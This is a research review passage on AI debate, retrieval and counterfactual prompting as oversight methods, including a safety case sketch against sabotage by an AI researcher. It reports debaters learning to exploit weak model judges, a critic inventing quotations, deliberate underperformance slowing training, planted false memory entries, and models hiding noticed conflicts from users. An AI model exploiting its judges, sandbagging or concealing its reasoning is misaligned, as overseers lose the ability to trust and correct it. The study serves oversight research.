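The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judges were weaker open models, tested on 28 problems. In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made Alice win more often, even though her solutions were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further with programming and ARC puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. For proofs, letting Alice think for longer worked better than debate. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made almost no difference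 on any of the three tasks.

That last result seems to conflict with what Kenton and colleagues found. In their preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic, and they concluded that training Bob alongside Alice was essential. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments put very different amounts of pressure on Alice. Choosing the best of ten solutions can't teach her a new habit that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained critic may be good enough until Alice learns something it doesn't catch. Arcadia Alignment suggests a similar explanation but regards the question as open.

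A toy experiment from August 2026 gives a different reason to doubt that critics do what the theory predicts. It reused the 2018 image game, with a small network as the judge and players that search through the possible moves. A player names what an image shows, and the judge sees four of its 36 squares. With a fixed judge and no opponent, searching harder for convincing squares made the player's answers 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate, depending on the images. With an opponent, accuracy stayed within about 4 points of its starting level.

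But the starting point was the judge's average opinion over random squares, and debate never beat that by more than 3 points. When the researchers trained the judge on true labels for each version of the game, debate no longer clearly beat consultancy. On handwritten digits, the better debate formats and consultancy all reached about 94%. So the opponent mostly stopped the player from exploiting the judge and did little to extend what the judge could decide.

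Kenton and colleagues' main result fits this reading, since their critic kept a frozen judge from getting worse but raised peak accuracy only slightly. The image game may still underrate debate, because its players couldn't put arguments into words and because random squares of a picture usually point towards the right answer, unlike random lines from the 400-page drug-trial file.

### Training under the prover-estimator rules

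Guan and Hou tested the prover-estimator rules, which none of the experiments above used, with Llama models of one to eight billion parameters on questions about long stories. The rules reward the prover for predicting where the estimator's probabilities are wrong. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match its probabilities to a stronger model's verdicts, and trained the prover by reinforcement learning.

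The models learned very little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the story in its prompt.

Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions break down under this kind of training, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The first conclusion is fair, because the theory assumes a well-calibrated estimator, sensible subclaims and players that respond well to each other, and they got none of these. But their evidence doesn't establish that the failure is structural. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from its original behaviour stayed almost flat, so the prover had hardly responded to the rewards, and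 the experiment can't show what the rewards would teach players that did learn from them. Guan and Hou also list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and say that the results don't refute the framework.

### Debate as a source of training labels

Debate can also improve training when the model itself isn't trained to debate. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers. They trained a group of four smaller models on the questions, the debates and the true answers. These smaller models labelled a second set of questions, and the large model trained on their labels. The table gives the accuracy of the final model, with the small model alone and training on true answers for comparison.

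| Task | Small model alone | Trained on its ordinary labels | Trained on labels made with debate | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| Common-sense reading questions | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

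On the science questions, debate raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 44% to 76%, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points because the gap was small. The last row provides no evidence that debate helps. Guessing would score about 50%, and even the model trained on true answers did barely better, so there was almost no gap for debate to recover, even though it recovered 70% of it. The other three tasks show a small, consistent benefit.

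Elasky and colleagues obtained larger improvements in labels for programs and puzzles but didn't train a model on them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they name research proposals and experimental plans as the long-term target, but they began with code and logic because they could check those labels. Labels that are better on average may not produce a better model, since training also rewards the model for finding cases where the labels are wrong.

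### From debate training to an honest model

The most detailed argument for relying on debate training is UK AISI's safety case sketch of 2025. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI researcher inside an AI company, working in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example with false results. The argument has four steps:

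1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. When they play those strategies, the model's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the model is in use keeps that share below a limit $\epsilon$.
4. In this setting, errors that rare can't add up to serious harm.

In this argument, "honest" means only that the model gives correct answers. If the model takes $n$ actions with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, the expected number of bad actions is at most $\epsilon n$. With 10,000 actions and an error rate of 0.1%, that is at most ten. Sabotage that needs a hundred bad actions would then be very unlikely, but the argument does not rule out sabotage that needs only one. It therefore applies only in settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

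For the finished paper, UK AISI adds a stricter check that repeats the debate several times and accepts the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating a debate guards against the judge's random mistakes but not its predictable ones.

Each step depends on further premises, and the experiments bear on only some of them.

| Premise | What the experiments add |
|---|---|
| Training finds good strategies for both debaters | Mixed. In the runs of Kenton and colleagues, both players improved and then levelled off. In those of Guan and Hou, they barely learned. |
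| Neither debater holds back during training | Little. Training overrode an instruction to answer wrongly, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test a learned habit. |
| False arguments that nobody can refute don't win | Nothing. None of the experiments set out to build such arguments. |
| The judge makes few systematic errors | Evidence against it for weak model judges, which both Alice and Bob learned to exploit. |
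| Continued training keeps errors rare during use | Nothing. The experiments ended with training. |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | Nothing. This depends on where the company uses the model. |

Even the first premise has weaker support than the levelling-off suggests. When Kenton and colleagues matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and Alice after about 40%. They saw no clear sign that the players were cycling through the same strategies. But Alice didn't become as accurate as training on true answers would have made her, and the researchers don't know why. She may have reached the best strategy against that judge, or training may have stalled before finding a better one.

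UK AISI doesn't consider the argument strong with current techniques and expects good human judgement to be among the hardest premises to secure. It also considers the risk that a model holds back to be a major gap. A model that avoids trying a good strategy is never rewarded for using it, so its training can look finished when it isn't. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates can both slow the removal of deliberate underperformance, but Kenton and colleagues found longer debates most useful when the judge is weak.

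## Retrieved sources for the model and the judge

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution it was attacking. A simple program can catch this by searching the solution for the quoted words. *Retrieval* extends this idea by fetching documents from outside the model and giving them to the model or the judge. An answer can then rest on a source that someone can open, as well as on what the model learned in training.

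### From a question to a cited passage

Most retrieval systems work in four steps:

1. Form a query. The system turns the question into one or more searches.
2. Rank passages. A program scores the passages in a collection against the query.
3. Fill the prompt. The program copies the best few passages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. Cite. The model answers and gives the number of the passage behind each statement.

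BM25, a common ranking method, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Other systems compare embeddings, so a passage can match a query in meaning without sharing any words with it.

What a search finds depends heavily on the query. In the drug-trial file, a BM25 search for "Does the drug lower mortality?" would return the summary and the results table, which share its words. The line in the appendix might read "events were recorded for completers only", which would score zero because it shares no words with the query. A search for patients who left the trial would do better, but someone has to think of asking about them, just as an overseer has to think of the right subquestion.

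Ranking also depends on qualities that have little to do with truth. *MillStone* (2025) describes earlier studies in which relevance to the topic was the main factor in how persuasive a document was to a model. Adding statistics and quotations to a page also raised its rank in searches run by language models.

Background that doesn't contain the answer may help by making the question clearer. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026), one model removed the answers from background passages, and another used those passages to rewrite the questions. This raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 13.9% to 37.2% on some of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Across the paper's tests, putting the same background in front of the original question helped much less.

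However, the rewriting model had also seen the correct answers. In one example from another test, it rewrote a question about what kind of lasers use zinc sulfide crystals to ask which part of the electromagnetic spectrum those lasers operate in. The background passage doesn't mention the spectrum, so the idea may have come from the answer. The researchers discarded rewrites that seemed to reveal too much, but hints like this could still explain part of the gain.

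### Who reads the passages

Retrieved passages can give the answering model information that splitting a question can't. In the creatine example, the model could have read a study published last month. But the judge would still see only the model's account of it.

If the system splits the question, each subquestion can have its own search. The copy looking for excluded patients can search for "withdrew" or "discontinued", and the passages it finds don't have to share prompt space with the results table. But no copy sees everything, so a contradiction between two branches will go unnoticed unless the overseer compares them.

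Debaters have a reason to search for whatever the other side left out, so the judge may need to read only a line or two. The judge can also receive the search results directly, which removes the debaters' influence over what the judge reads but leaves more to read and nobody to point out which lines matter.

### When the judge lacks a fact

Retrieval helps most when a judge lacks only a fact needed to reach the right verdict. Suppose a line in a drug trial's appendix says that the analysis left out patients who stopped treatment. That line is enough for a judge who understands why leaving them out can make the drug look better, but a judge who doesn't could read it and still accept the claim. Someone checking a flawed proof may also see every step and miss the mistake, and a search for related theorems may only give them more to read.

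Debates about hidden stories are the clearest case of missing facts, because the judges could read well but couldn't see the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let debaters mark words as quotations, which a program then checks against the story. It labels exact matches as verified and anything else as unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The judge can then settle a dispute about what the story says without trusting either debater, which probably explains much of the large gain in accuracy from those debates. However, model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite the instructions.

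### Showing evidence or showing a conclusion

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared showing people what a fact-checking assistant found, what it concluded, or both. They trained a model to check single sentences from the replies of Gemini, Google's chatbot. The model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they show, and gives a verdict. Different groups of people saw different parts of its report. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the model had low confidence, and its verdicts on them were right only 60.5% of the time.

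| Help | Accuracy on all 280 | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did very well when it was right, but much worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. This is *over-reliance*, trusting help so much that one's own judgement gets worse. Search results and quotations alone helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that a person can still use the right page when the model has found it but misread it.

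The evidence of over-reliance is strong, but the six-point gain from quotations is less certain. It was the only clear improvement among nine kinds of help, and even if none of them had any real effect, at least one would show a result this strong nearly one time in five. The gain also disappeared in a later round, after the same pool of people had become much better at the task with practice. In that round, reports with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than they were on their own.

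Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, showing people two full reports that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%, not clearly different from accuracy without help. The test put debate at a disadvantage because neither report answered the other, the model hadn't learned to argue both sides, and people had twice as much to read as with any other kind of help.

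Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, where 162 people did an easier task. Participants checked answers about three articles on threatened animals, and 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 85.7% for the group given the whole article, 83.1% for the group given the three passages that BM25 ranked highest, and 80.8% for the group given a model's explanation. These differences could be due to chance.

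However, the groups made very different mistakes. People accepted 71.5% of answers with the article, 64.7% with passages and 86.5% with explanations. Together with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers after reading an explanation, compared with 26% with the article and 19% with passages. Passages made people too suspicious, and they rejected about 16% of the right answers.

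The explanations were unfair advice. Participants believed that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It was therefore closer to a consultant than an independent checker.

Explanations did less harm in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), where 208 people saw a model's verdicts on claims, with two source documents they could open on the same screen. They used a wrong verdict about 36% of the time without an explanation, and 32% or 39% with one, depending on its type. Explanations did reduce reading, with 55–57% of people who had one opening all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of deciding, which may have made it easier to reject a doubtful verdict. Without source names, some people took the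 presence of numbers as a sign of credibility.

### Searching during a debate

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has one debater search a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other search the live web. In each round, a debater reads its opponent's last answer, writes a new query, receives three documents and answers again. The debate ends early if the two agree and their answers pass automatic checks. Otherwise, a judge decides after three rounds. The debaters try to reach agreement, unlike in a zero-sum debate.

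They tested this on four sets of 200 claims using GPT-4o-mini, which averaged 47.0% on its own. The table shows their results averaged over the four sets.

| What the two debaters could search | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% |
| Both Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Both the web | 62.9% |
| One Wikipedia, one the web | 71.0% |

Access to documents raised accuracy by about 11 points, and having different sources raised it by another eight. Searching again in response to the opponent mattered much less. When the debaters had to keep their first query, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on any of the four sets. An earlier method that retrieves documents once, before the debate, averaged 68.0%, compared with 71.0% for repeated searching, and this difference could be due to chance. With a Llama model, the averages were 56.5% and 74.0%, so repeated searching may matter more for some models.

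Debate can also produce training data. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) uses debates about conflicting documents to create examples and trains a single model on them, which is a form of distillation.

### Voting over searches

Jain and colleagues' fact-checker combines retrieval with voting. It makes 50 attempts at each sentence, discards those in the wrong format, and takes the most common verdict. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, this verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. When more than 62% of the attempts agreed, the verdict was right about 92% of the time.

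The researchers kept those verdicts and sent the remaining 280 sentences to people, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations, though some of that two-point gain may come from practice, because this group could include people from earlier rounds. Nobody checks the roughly 125 wrong verdicts on which most attempts agreed, so those errors remain however well people judge the other 280 sentences.

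### Accurate quotations can still mislead

A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but it can't confirm that the quotation is representative. In the story experiments, Khan and colleagues examined cases where human judges reached the wrong verdict after hearing a single consultant. In 74% of these cases, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultant often quoted passages that seemed to support the false answer and avoided those that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence, but they couldn't tell whether a consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed.

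Debate gives an opponent a reason to produce the missing passage, but the opponent has to choose quotations well. The honest side's poor choices contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations, as with Ought's film reviews.

Debaters can manipulate a judge even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters who report only truths can still shape what the judge believes by choosing what else to mention and how to frame it. Model judges may also fail to object when their instructions tell them to. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave model judges a "conflicting" verdict to use for claims that are literally true but leave out important context, and the judges used it too rarely.

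### Conflicting and planted documents

Documents can disagree because one is false or because they concern different things. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, give the example of asking when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and a professor of the same name in 1956, but a planted document gives the year as 1998. Their system gives each document to a separate copy of a model. Another model call summarises the copies' answers, and each copy can then revise its own. The final answer should include both real dates and leave out the false one.

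The new system improved accuracy over earlier retrieval methods by up to 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and up to 15.8 points on questions with false documents. A harder test of 500 questions combined ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant documents. The best earlier method got 32.6% of these exactly right. Accuracy fell when one answer had many more supporting documents than another, and the new system reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

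Many systems settle such conflicts before the debaters see them, for example by keeping only the newest fact. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the story debates, tested this approach in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*. They planted false facts in the shared memory of three debaters and dated them 30 days after the true ones. When the debaters received only the top-ranked version, the planted answer won in 22 of 122 cases. When they received every version, with the author and other details, it won in seven. A score for overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1, rose from 0.116 to 0.456.

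The benefit depended on retrieving the contradiction. With the original settings, retrieval kept only 40 candidate facts and missed about three quarters of the planted ones, and the measured gain was only 0.084. In a second test with Wikipedia paragraphs, the improvement was smaller and was clear only on questions where a conflict had reached the debaters.

The researchers also tried to block false facts with a filter that favoured names already in the memory, but it rejected only three of the 122. The planted answers always used names from the memory, while only 53% of the true answers did, so the planted answers often looked better supported.

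### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation may lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. Jeong and colleagues check for this by splitting an answer into statements and asking a model whether each one follows from the retrieved text. The score is

$$F = \frac{\text{statements that follow from the text}}{\text{all statements}}$$

and an answer needs at least 0.7 to pass. Suppose a summary of the drug trial makes ten statements, nine of them about doses and dates, and the tenth is that the drug lowers mortality. If the cited pages support only the first nine, the summary scores 0.9 and passes. A system that cares about one conclusion should therefore check that conclusion separately.

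Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an answer is correct, because the score measures agreement with the retrieved pages, which may be false or incomplete. The death rates of 5% and 10%, for example, do appear in the results table. Jain and colleagues warned participants that a quotation was certain to come from the web page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

### Agreement among readers of the same page

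Voting can't correct an error that comes from a page every sample has read. Suppose one page in five on some subject is wrong, and a model always repeats what it reads. If nine samples each read a page chosen at random, the majority will be wrong about 2% of the time. If all nine read the same randomly chosen page, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and the vote will be unanimous whether the page is right or wrong.

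In practice, samples that use the same search engine fall between these extremes because they write similar queries and receive many of the same results. This may explain why Jeong and colleagues' debaters scored lower when both used the same tool. People can make a similar mistake. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

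Ten news sites may all repeat one press release, so reading different pages isn't always enough. Counting the sources that got their information separately is a better guide than counting the samples or pages that agree.

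## Asking what the answer would be if more were known

Instead of searching for a missing fact, one can ask a model what it would answer if it had the fact. "What if you knew" prompting is not the name of one established method, but the phrase fits three kinds of prompt that researchers have mostly studied separately. In the drug-trial example, the judge could write:

- **Supposing a particular fact:** "Suppose the death rates leave out patients who stopped treatment. How likely is it that the drug lowers mortality?"
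- **Supposing a better-informed or longer-thinking person:** "What would a statistician conclude after a month with this file?"
- **Stating relevant knowledge first:** "List what you know about how drug trials can mislead, then say whether this drug lowers mortality."

In each case the model has only the prompt and what it learned in training, so any improvement has to come from using these better.

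### Finding out what an answer depends on

Suppose a model that has read only the summary estimates a 75% chance that the drug lowers mortality. The judge then asks what the chance would be if the death rates left out patients who stopped treatment, and the answer drops to 20%. The answer is 80% if the rates include everyone. The judge still doesn't know whether the rates leave anyone out, but now knows that the verdict depends on it and can spend the hour trying to find out. If an irrelevant detail, such as the tablets being blue, had changed the answer just as much, the judge would have had reason to distrust all the answers.

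The wording of the supposition matters, because learning that something happened is different from making it happen. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives the example of 500 batteries, some charged slowly and some fast. Of the slowly charged ones, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. But if someone picked any of the 500 at random and charged it slowly, its chance of keeping most of its capacity would be 52.6%, because technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a better production line. Similarly, learning that a patient stopped taking the drug suggests that the patient was getting worse, while supposing that doctors stopped it at random does not. The seven models Potash tested nearly always handled this difference correctly, though two confused the questions once each.

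### Checking whether the answers fit together

The judge can also use the supposed cases to test the direct answer. Let $A$ be the claim that the drug lowers mortality and $B$ the possibility that the death rates leave out patients who stopped treatment. If the model puts $P(B)$ at 0.3, its other answers imply

$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\neg B)\,P(A \mid \neg B) = 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.62$$

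The direct answer was 0.75, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. That answer would fit the two conditional answers only if $P(B)$ were about 8%, so perhaps the model barely took missing patients into account until the judge brought them up. The judge should ask each question in a separate call so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another.

This check needs no answer key, so it is useful for questions nobody can mark. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind, including this one, for models that predict future events. They counted a failure when a model's answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check described earlier 47% of the time on questions from prediction markets and 45% on questions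 based on news articles.

Some checks are much more closely correlated with accuracy than others. One of the ten requires that $P(A)$ times $P(B \mid A)$ equal the probability of both events. Across the models tested, failing this check correlated with making worse predictions at between 0.69 and 0.92, depending on the questions and the measure. For the check worked out above, the range was −0.11 to 0.77, so it isn't a dependable way to choose between models. The set of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

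Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that gives every event a 50% chance passes the check above without using any information about the events. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

So it isn't obvious that the judge should replace 0.75 with 0.62. Potash's experiment, published in October 2026, tests this with invented records, such as how often several news sources have been right. Each model estimated the probability of a claim directly, and then again supposing that a particular source was careful or careless. If $p$ is the direct answer and $q$ the one implied by the supposed cases, Potash measures the mismatch as

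$$r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For 0.75 and 0.62, $r$ is 0.61. The average size of the mismatch was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on simple problems that stated every number. Most did worst on problems that linked several claims and described probabilities in words such as "usually". These problems are closer to what a real file contains.

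In every model, larger mismatches went with larger errors, partly because two different estimates of the same probability can't both be right. But the estimate from the supposed cases was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39–49% of the time, depending on the model. When the two were far apart, the estimate from the supposed cases was closer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5, though these figures come from only 25 and 32 cases. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to check an answer more closely, but not to replace it with the average.

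Asking a question again in different words sometimes helps because repetition, like majority voting, removes scattered errors but leaves systematic ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average mismatch, but over three wordings of a question, most of GLM's cancelled out while much of Gemini's remained.

### Predicting a person with more time

The online essay *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training models to predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. Asked for an essay on the Civil War, the model would predict what the user would write after several hours of research. This is attractive because such a prediction has a right answer, which leaves less room for the model to develop aims of its own.

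The essay presents IDA as a way of extending this to much longer work, using a tree of short-lived copies in place of one person working for a year. IDA therefore gives some meaning to "what would I conclude after a year?", because it specifies who does the work and how they combine it. A prompt specifies neither, so the model has to guess the conclusion. A model that couldn't do a year's work on the drug trial has little to base its guess on except what conclusions of long investigations usually look like.

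The prediction also becomes harder to check as the supposed knowledge grows. If a model predicts what judges would say after one more hour with the file, researchers can give some judges that hour and compare their answers with the prediction. They could do the same with a month for a few judges, at great expense, but not with a thousand years of study or with knowledge that no person has. Very different predictions about the last two cases would fit everything anyone has observed, so researchers can't use training or testing to choose between them.

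The supposition also becomes vague. In the essay's example, it is unclear what it would mean for someone to spend a year perfecting an email to their manager. If the user also has a million dollars to hire help, the model has to predict the people hired, some of whom may be dishonest. The far end of the essay's scale is the ordinary AI assistant, a helper who does all the work for free. No such person existed before chatbots, so there was nobody to compare the prediction with.

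### Writing the extra knowledge down

*Imitative generalisation* stays anchored to human judgement for longer by replacing "if you knew more" with notes that someone could read. Christiano proposed it, and Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. The aim is to answer as people would if they had learned from all the data the model has learned from, which may be far more than anyone could read.

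Barnes's example is labelling photographs of dogs by breed. The labellers don't know the breeds, but they have one set of photographs with the right labels and need to label a second set. The method goes as follows:

1. Search for notes $z$ that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right labels on the first set.
2. Give people the best notes and have them label a sample of the second set.
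3. Train a model to imitate those labels, and use it on the rest.

The search looks for the notes with the highest value of

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes. The second adds up the probabilities people would give to the right label $y$ for each photograph $x$ in the first set if they took the notes as true. People can't rate all the candidate notes, so models learn to predict both judgements.

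Suppose every husky in the first set is standing on snow, but some in the second set are on grass. The notes "a husky looks like a wolf" and "if the bottom of the picture is white, it's a husky" fit the first set equally well. An ordinary neural network might learn either rule. If people find the wolf note 100 times as plausible as the other, it scores higher by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The search then chooses the wolf note, which also works for the huskies on grass.

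For drug trials, the notes might include a rule that counting only patients who finish treatment tends to exaggerate benefits. Researchers could score the rule on old trials whose claims later trials confirmed or refuted. A judge could then read the rule and apply it to the new file.

The method stays tied to human judgement because people can read the notes and say what follows from them. This tie weakens when the notes become very long, and Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could then find the relevant passages. Some knowledge, such as what a model has learned about how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. The first term also favours whatever people already find plausible, which could lead to a true but surprising explanation being rejected. Barnes describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

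### Stating knowledge before answering

Prompting a model to write down relevant facts before it answers is an older idea and has been tested more. In 2022, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues called it *generated-knowledge prompting*. They showed the model five hand-written examples of questions paired with useful facts, then had it produce facts for a new question.

Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, dropped the examples. One copy of a model lists facts relevant to the question, and a second copy receives those facts with the question, as if the user had supplied them. The table gives the average accuracy of three open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The first test asks which objects share materials, and the other three are published sets of common-sense or school science questions.

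| Prompt | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58.7% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 85.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 65.3% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| Facts from another copy | 67.7% | 79.8% | 77.8% | 85.8% |

Stating facts helped most, compared with asking directly, on the shared-materials questions and on StrategyQA, where a question often needs several facts combined. It made no difference on OpenBookQA, and the three-point gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance, since the test used 200 questions. Yu and colleagues also tried smaller models on the shared-materials questions. These models did little better than guessing even when the researchers supplied the relevant facts, so the problem wasn't a lack of facts.

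*SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, in which a model writes and answers three questions about a topic before answering the one it was given. The prompt also included retrieved Wikipedia passages. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, the method raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score by two to four points on each of three tests. GPT-4o improved from 92.7% to 96.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but not on the other two. Writing ten questions instead of three made no consistent difference.

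These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Reasoning models already write at length before they answer, so a separate request for background facts probably adds less than it did. More writing also doesn't guarantee better judgement. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, those that led a model to reason at greater length did not produce more consistent answers.

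The list of facts may still be useful to the judge, who can check each one against a source. But giving the unchecked list to a second copy of the model can reinforce a mistake, because the copy receives false claims in the same form as true ones.

### When a model ignores the supposition

A supposition often contradicts something the model learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

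In the tests, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Both scored at least 90% when the fact they were asked to assume agreed with what they had learned. When the fact was new, such as rain causing a boy to eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to around 50%, the same as guessing. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy with new facts to about 90% but barely helped with contradictory ones.

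However, some of the contradictory questions are hard to mark. In one, the model is given the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand and must answer whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. Following the chain of causes gives the answer yes, but someone who fully accepted the premise could still answer no, since too much rain can kill a cactus.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, avoided most of this difficulty by using logic problems, where the conclusion either follows from the premises or doesn't. Eleven models averaged 72% when the problems agreed with their stored knowledge and 58% when they conflicted with it, despite instructions to reason only from the premises. Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap, but some problems involving "not" widened it to more than 30 points. Prompting the model to first say whether the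 conclusion was believable in the real world halved the gap to seven points and raised overall accuracy by four points.

Newer models still have trouble with longer suppositions. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5% of its weaker answers, and the other models did so in 30–39% of theirs. Missing or unsupported causal steps were more common, appearing in 49–70% of weaker answers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, scored the answers. Its scores agreed fairly well with people's, but they measure how well an answer explains its steps, not whether the imagined history is correct.

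*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes such failures to training data, which consists mostly of questions about the world as it is. If so, the problem should be worst for suppositions about knowledge that no writer has had, which are the ones oversight needs most.

### When a model accepts a false supposition

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat a false statement in the prompt as true. Which mistake they make depends largely on how convincing the statement is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments that seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when a passage had one name swapped for another. When Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, models followed the passages 96% of the time. In a third experiment, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate on tasks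 that relied on stored knowledge, but 33.7% accurate when a highly plausible text contradicted that knowledge.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026) examines whether models mention such conflicts. False documents about psychology misled the models most, and openly false claims misled them least. The models were also least likely to point out the conflict when the documents were about psychology. The usual failure was "silent adoption", in which the model followed the document without registering any conflict. Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

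An absurd supposition may therefore have too little effect, while a plausible one may have too much, which is more dangerous for a judge. "Suppose the patients who stopped treatment were no different from those who finished" sounds reasonable, but it would hide the flaw in the trial. If that sentence stays in the prompt, later answers may treat it as a finding. Asking each hypothetical question in a fresh call prevents this. Asking about the opposite case as well and weighing both by their probabilities, as in the check above, also prevents it, because the judge never has to take either case as true.

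### Sounding like an expert

Asking a model for an expert's opinion can change how its answer sounds without changing how much knowledge went into it. In a small demonstration in the essay on amplifiers, Claude Opus 4 predicted the essay's finished text from an outline and some of the author's earlier writing. The draft was much closer to the author's style than an assistant's usual prose, but it still needed significant edits, and some parts had to be written from scratch. Matching someone's style from samples is much easier than knowing what they would have found out in another month of research.

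A judge could easily mistake one for the other. Liu and colleagues found that needless jargon helped shift people's verdicts in debates, and a model answering as a statistician will naturally use more of it. The fair test is to take files whose right verdicts the experimenter knows, ask the same questions with and without the expert prompt, and count the right answers. If the model answering as a statistician mentions confidence intervals but accepts the same misleading summaries, the prompt has only made the mistake harder to spot.

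## Combining the methods in one procedure

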